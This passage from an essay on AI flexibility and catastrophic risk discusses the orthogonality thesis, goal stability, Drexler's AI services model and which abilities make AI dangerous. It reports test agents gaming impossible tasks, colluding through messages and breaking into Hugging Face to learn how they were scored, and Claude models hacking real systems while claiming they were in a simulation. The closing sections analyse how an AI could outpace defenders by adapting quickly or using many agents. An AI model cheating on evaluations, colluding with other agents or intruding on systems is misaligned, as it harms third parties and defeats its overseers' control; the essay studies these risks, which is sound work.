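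The resemblance may exist because a shared workspace is a good solution that many kinds of learner arrive at, much as birds and mammals seem to have evolved similar brain circuits separately. Or the model may have learned our way of organizing thoughts from text that people wrote. If the first explanation is right, a very different kind of machine would probably have a workspace too. Language models can't settle the question, because they learned from human text. It would help to look for a workspace in a flexible system that was not trained on human text.

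Some researchers think that all capable models tend toward the same internal picture of the world, whatever their training. Pierucci and colleagues report that a later analysis found much weaker evidence of this after correcting for the size of the models. Different models still tended to represent the same things as most similar to one another, but the overall structure of their representations matched much less. Even if all models did develop the same picture of the world, it would not necessarily match ours.

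Models can also reach the same answers as people by unfamiliar methods. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how a version of Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another determined that the last digit had to be 5, and together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, the method children learn at school, rather than the method it had used.

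A model's written reasoning can be just as misleading about more serious matters. Pierucci and colleagues recount an Anthropic investigation of security tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after being told that everything was simulated. One model, Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making this clearer to the model did not reliably stop it. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model "believed" from what it wrote.

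Training could also make future models less like us. When a program can check the results of a task, training rewards whatever works, whether or not a person would do it that way. Models that work together may become even less like us. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments in which programs trained to cooperate developed codes that worked almost perfectly but that people could hardly interpret. In other experiments, programs began with ordinary language but gradually made it less human, because their training rewarded only success at the task.

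AlphaZero gives some reason to think that such machines needn't become incomprehensible. It learned chess without human examples, yet grandmasters could learn from it, apparently because both had studied the same game. People and machines also share the real world, but it is much more complex than chess, and a machine need not have the same goals in it as people do.

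## How much flexibility a catastrophe would require

A machine can be flexible about how it reaches a goal without being flexible about the goal itself. Beth, the driver who studied the map, can find her way to any address in town, but the map doesn't help her decide where to go. Flexibility about means makes a machine with a harmful goal more dangerous, because it can get around whatever people put in its way. The machine might be safer if it could also recognize that its goal was bad and give it up. Some philosophers think that any machine flexible enough about means to threaten humanity would also be able to reconsider its goals.

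### Intelligence and final goals

The orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), supports the opposite view. It states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal" in that they can vary independently, like the two axes of a graph. By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and still spend its time counting the grains of sand on one island.

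Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also separates intelligence from being reasonable, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain as anyone does, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute it, but the man could still be an excellent planner, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

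In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, as a theoretical example of a superintelligent agent that could have essentially any goal. AIXI's formula for maximizing reward stays the same whether the rewards are for proving theorems or for making paperclips.

The thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't imply that machines will probably have terrible goals, or that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they want.

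### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The usual case for catastrophic risk combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both claims but think they are true only of different sorts of intelligence, so the two don't form a valid argument together.

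The claim that people could lose control of a superintelligence is about general intelligence, meaning the kind humans have, but more of it. People can question whether their goals are worth pursuing, so a machine that far exceeded them in virtually all domains of interest presumably could too. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. A chess program has plenty of that skill but has no information about the world beyond the board, so it is hard to see how it could escape anyone's control.

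Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who warn about AI expect such a program to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it would win more often if it killed everyone. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. If it can consider the whole world in order to win, they see no reason why it wouldn't also consider whether to win.

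They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to notice when events on the battlefield have changed the problem, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They doubt that anything could threaten humanity without the general's ability, which they think would also let it reflect on its goals.

However, the general in this example never gives up the goal of winning the war. She drops a lesser goal because it no longer serves a greater one, so she is flexible only about means. Some real generals have decided that a war was unjust and refused to fight it, but they already cared about justice.

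### Why a machine might keep its goal

Müller and Cannon's critics concede that a superintelligence could examine its goals but deny that this would give it a motive to change them. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips would result from each. It would almost certainly make fewer paperclips if it switched, so it keeps its original goal.

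In some cases, however, a machine would change its goal. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip machine. It offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip machine adopts the new goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the machine refuses. The paperclip machine then changes its goal because doing so is better for its original goal of making paperclips.

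Leonard Dung makes a similar reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The orthogonality thesis could be true even if a superintelligence had to be superb at moral reasoning, because the thesis is only that the machine wouldn't have to care about the conclusions. Similarly, a scholar of religion can know exactly which foods a faith forbids and still eat them, because the scholar doesn't belong to the faith.

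People sometimes change their deepest goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers give up food for a cause, though they still feel hungry. He also suggests that people and machines may differ in whether they revise their final goals. Häggström thinks we change our goals so readily because we don't know clearly what they are.

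The reply depends on the machine having one stable final goal, and Häggström admits that this assumption makes part of his argument circular. A machine might instead have several goals that conflict, as people often do, and no higher standard for choosing among them. Thinking about the conflict could then change what it does. Current language models learn from the writing of millions of people with different values, so they may be more like this machine than like the paperclip machine.

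The reply would also fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes an agent act on them. Häggström is skeptical of this combination but can't rule it out. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral truths. Only 41 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that sincere moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them. Dung argues that even if this second view is true, it would not stop a machine from killing. Supporters of the view usually accept that someone could write excellent papers on ethics without feeling any need to act on them, but say that this person isn't making sincere moral judgments. In the same way, a machine could know all the arguments against killing and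 kill anyway, without making sincere moral judgments.

Dung leaves open whether every goal is compatible with the training that produces broad abilities. Developers can train a program to maximize almost any score in a video game, including a badly chosen one, and some programs have learned to move in circles forever because it earned them points. Nobody knows whether a system that can solve a wide range of complex real-world problems could also be trained to pursue almost any goal. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If he is right, a machine that learned one without the other might be less capable in general.

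Even Müller and Cannon think that highly capable instrumental AI, which lacks general intelligence, could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. If so, the AI's particular abilities matter most.

### Which abilities matter

Perhaps a dangerous system would have to match people at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage in which Bostrom says that some profound issues arise only with machines intelligent enough to "substitute for humans across the board". One reason to think so is that a machine with a serious weakness depends on people to make up for it, for example to repair a power station.

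This is a good argument about a machine that wants to replace us and survive, but a weaker one about catastrophes in general, because a machine could do enormous damage and then stop working when the power failed. A machine may also be able to get help with the things it does badly. Suppose a plan has five steps, each requiring a different ability, and the machine has a 90 percent chance of success at each of the first four but only 10 percent at the fifth. Its chance of completing the plan is 0.9^4 × 0.1, or about 7 percent. If it can pay or trick someone to do the fifth step, with an 80 percent chance of success, its overall chance rises to about 52 percent.

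The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is superhuman in some fields and far worse than people in others. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain, she rejects the idea that AI must progress from narrow to human-level to superintelligent. On her view, an AI might become far better than people at some things without ever having a human-like mix of abilities. If so, it would be a mistake to wait until AI matches us in every field before taking precautions.

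But a pocket calculator is also superhuman in one field, so it matters which fields a savant system is good at. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the 2021 theorems about machines and being switched off, named three at a conference in October 2026. According to NDTV, he said that persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity are particularly important for an AI that might not reliably follow human intentions. He called present abilities "spiky", with models already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics, which is not one of the three, but sometimes lacking common sense.

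The three abilities on the list make up for many weaknesses. A machine that can persuade people doesn't need hands, because it can get someone else to do physical work. One that can break into computers may be able to get money, information and more computing power. It would need strategic thinking to decide which of these to pursue and what to do when someone objects.

These abilities are not very narrow, however. A good strategist has to understand people, organizations and technology, and cope with opponents who do unexpected things. A system that excelled at everything on Turner's list would therefore have to be quite flexible, even if it couldn't do some everyday tasks, such as folding laundry. Dung considers it plausible that a machine could overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it were superior in some strategically important domains. If a person supplied the strategy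 and the harmful goal, the machine could be even narrower.

### General ability from many services

The dangerous abilities could also be spread across many systems, with no single system having all of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that AI could become as capable as a superintelligence without anyone building a single machine with a mind and goals of its own. He called this idea Comprehensive AI Services.

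Drexler lays out the argument in his slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks. AI can automate tasks, so it can increasingly automate AI development. This would make AI technology improve faster and faster, until there was a service for nearly every task, including creating new services.

For example, a hospital might need software to read a new type of scan. One service could collect examples, another could train a program on them, and a third could test the program. The hospital would get a tool that only reads scans, much as Alice knows only the routes she has memorized. But the collection of services is flexible, because it can produce a tool for a job nobody had thought of. Drexler argues that the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence, and that the two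 can be separate, as they are in a scan reader that does its job without learning anything while it works.

Drexler thinks this arrangement would be safer, partly because the orthogonality thesis also applies to modest goals. If a very intelligent system can have almost any goal, its goal can be to translate one document by noon with a fixed amount of computing power. Such a system would have little reason to seek power or resist being switched off, because those steps mainly help with more ambitious goals. People could also use some services to check others. Drexler believes it would be easy to prevent superintelligent question-answering systems from colluding, because collusion is fragile.

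But he also says that the model "brings ample risks". People could use services to do harm, or to build the kind of independent agent that the model was meant to make unnecessary. If one service writes persuasive messages, another finds security flaws and a third makes plans, someone who connects them has the abilities on Turner's list. Drexler acknowledges that more research is needed on how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like a single agent.

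So the services model would reduce the danger from any one machine but move some of it to the people who order the services and to the connections between services. Whether the total danger is smaller depends on how well people control those connections. Companies also have a reason to sell agents that handle a whole project, because customers would rather not manage a hundred separate services.

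### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices.

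OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of how well they could exploit flaws in software. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

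Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found their answers, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. On July 11 they managed to run their own programs on the company's servers, and Hugging Face cut off their access two days later.

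The agents had inferred from a published description of the test that the check existed, but METR understands that OpenAI never used it, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. During the period METR studied, they never found the general method they were looking for. They also duplicated one another's work, got into conflicts and sometimes crashed their own runs.

Skill at hacking was important, but so was cooperation. One agent assigned work to many others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents acting as recruiters pressured others to take those risks, which is a kind of persuasion, though it was aimed at other AI agents rather than people. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones, even with much more time.

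According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. This fits Dung's view that a machine can reach a moral conclusion without a motive to act on it, although what a model writes is unreliable evidence of its motives. The agents' willingness to fail for the group's benefit fits less well with Häggström's picture of a machine with a single fixed goal. METR attributes that willingness partly to a general inclination to help their peers.

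The breach is quite strong evidence about uneven systems. On July 9, the day after the agents began exchanging messages, GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.78 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The plain harness lowered that score, and the main model in the attack was the unreleased one, whose score nobody has published. Still, a poor result on a test of flexibility clearly doesn't show that a system is harmless.

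The breach was not a catastrophe, and it is only limited evidence that systems like these could cause one. The agents were working on the sort of problem they were best at, with several days and a very large number of attempts. They worked entirely on computers and didn't need to persuade anyone. One of the investigators called the breach "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but that was a personal opinion.

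METR's account has limits too. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the records, which were too long for people to read in full. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and the report doesn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. It also repeats OpenAI's statements that agents had used such message boards during training since May and that they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

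### When defenders change the conditions

Hugging Face stopped the attack by changing the agents' situation. Whether this works against a more dangerous system depends on how quickly the system adapts. Suppose a system has broken into a network and needs 30 hours of work there to do serious damage. The defenders change something, such as the passwords or the software, when it breaks in and every 10 hours after that. After each change the system must find a new way to continue, but it keeps its progress.

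| Hours to adapt to each change | Hours of work between changes | Time until the damage is done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 34 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 60 hours |
| 9 | 1 | 300 hours |
| 10 or more | 0 | Never |

If the defenders need three days to find the machine and remove it completely, they are too late when it adapts in 1 or 5 hours, but well in time when it takes 9. Faster adaptation helps the machine most when its adaptation time is close to the time between the defenders' changes. Cutting the time to adapt from 9 hours to 5 saves the machine 240 hours, while cutting it from 5 hours to 1 saves only 26. A machine therefore only has to adapt somewhat faster than people change the conditions, which doesn't require superhuman flexibility. If the defenders made a change every 4 hours, a machine that needs 5 hours to adapt would never finish, and one that needs 1 hour would finish in 40 hours.

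A real machine would adapt to some changes faster than others. It might deal with a new password in minutes but be helpless if the company disconnected its computers and went back to paper and telephones. A machine like Müller and Cannon's foot soldier would keep trying to get back into the network. One more like their general would detect that the problem had changed and might start telephoning the staff. Some systems, like the Go program KataGo, don't adapt at all until their developers retrain them.

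Using many agents can also make up for a lack of flexibility. If one agent has a 10 percent chance of finding a way around a change within an hour, the chance that at least one of 50 agents searching independently will find one is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99 percent. The real advantage would be smaller because copies of the same model tend to try the same things, but the copies can share whatever one of them finds. In the Hugging Face breach, hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours of one agent finding a way to make progress.

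The length of the conflict also matters. Present systems are poor at accumulating knowledge over months, which would be a serious handicap in a long conflict with people who keep learning, but would hardly matter in an attack that lasts a weekend. If the attack does irreversible damage before people notice it, the machine never has to adapt to their response. A machine as inflexible as Alice would then be enough, provided it had already memorized the route.
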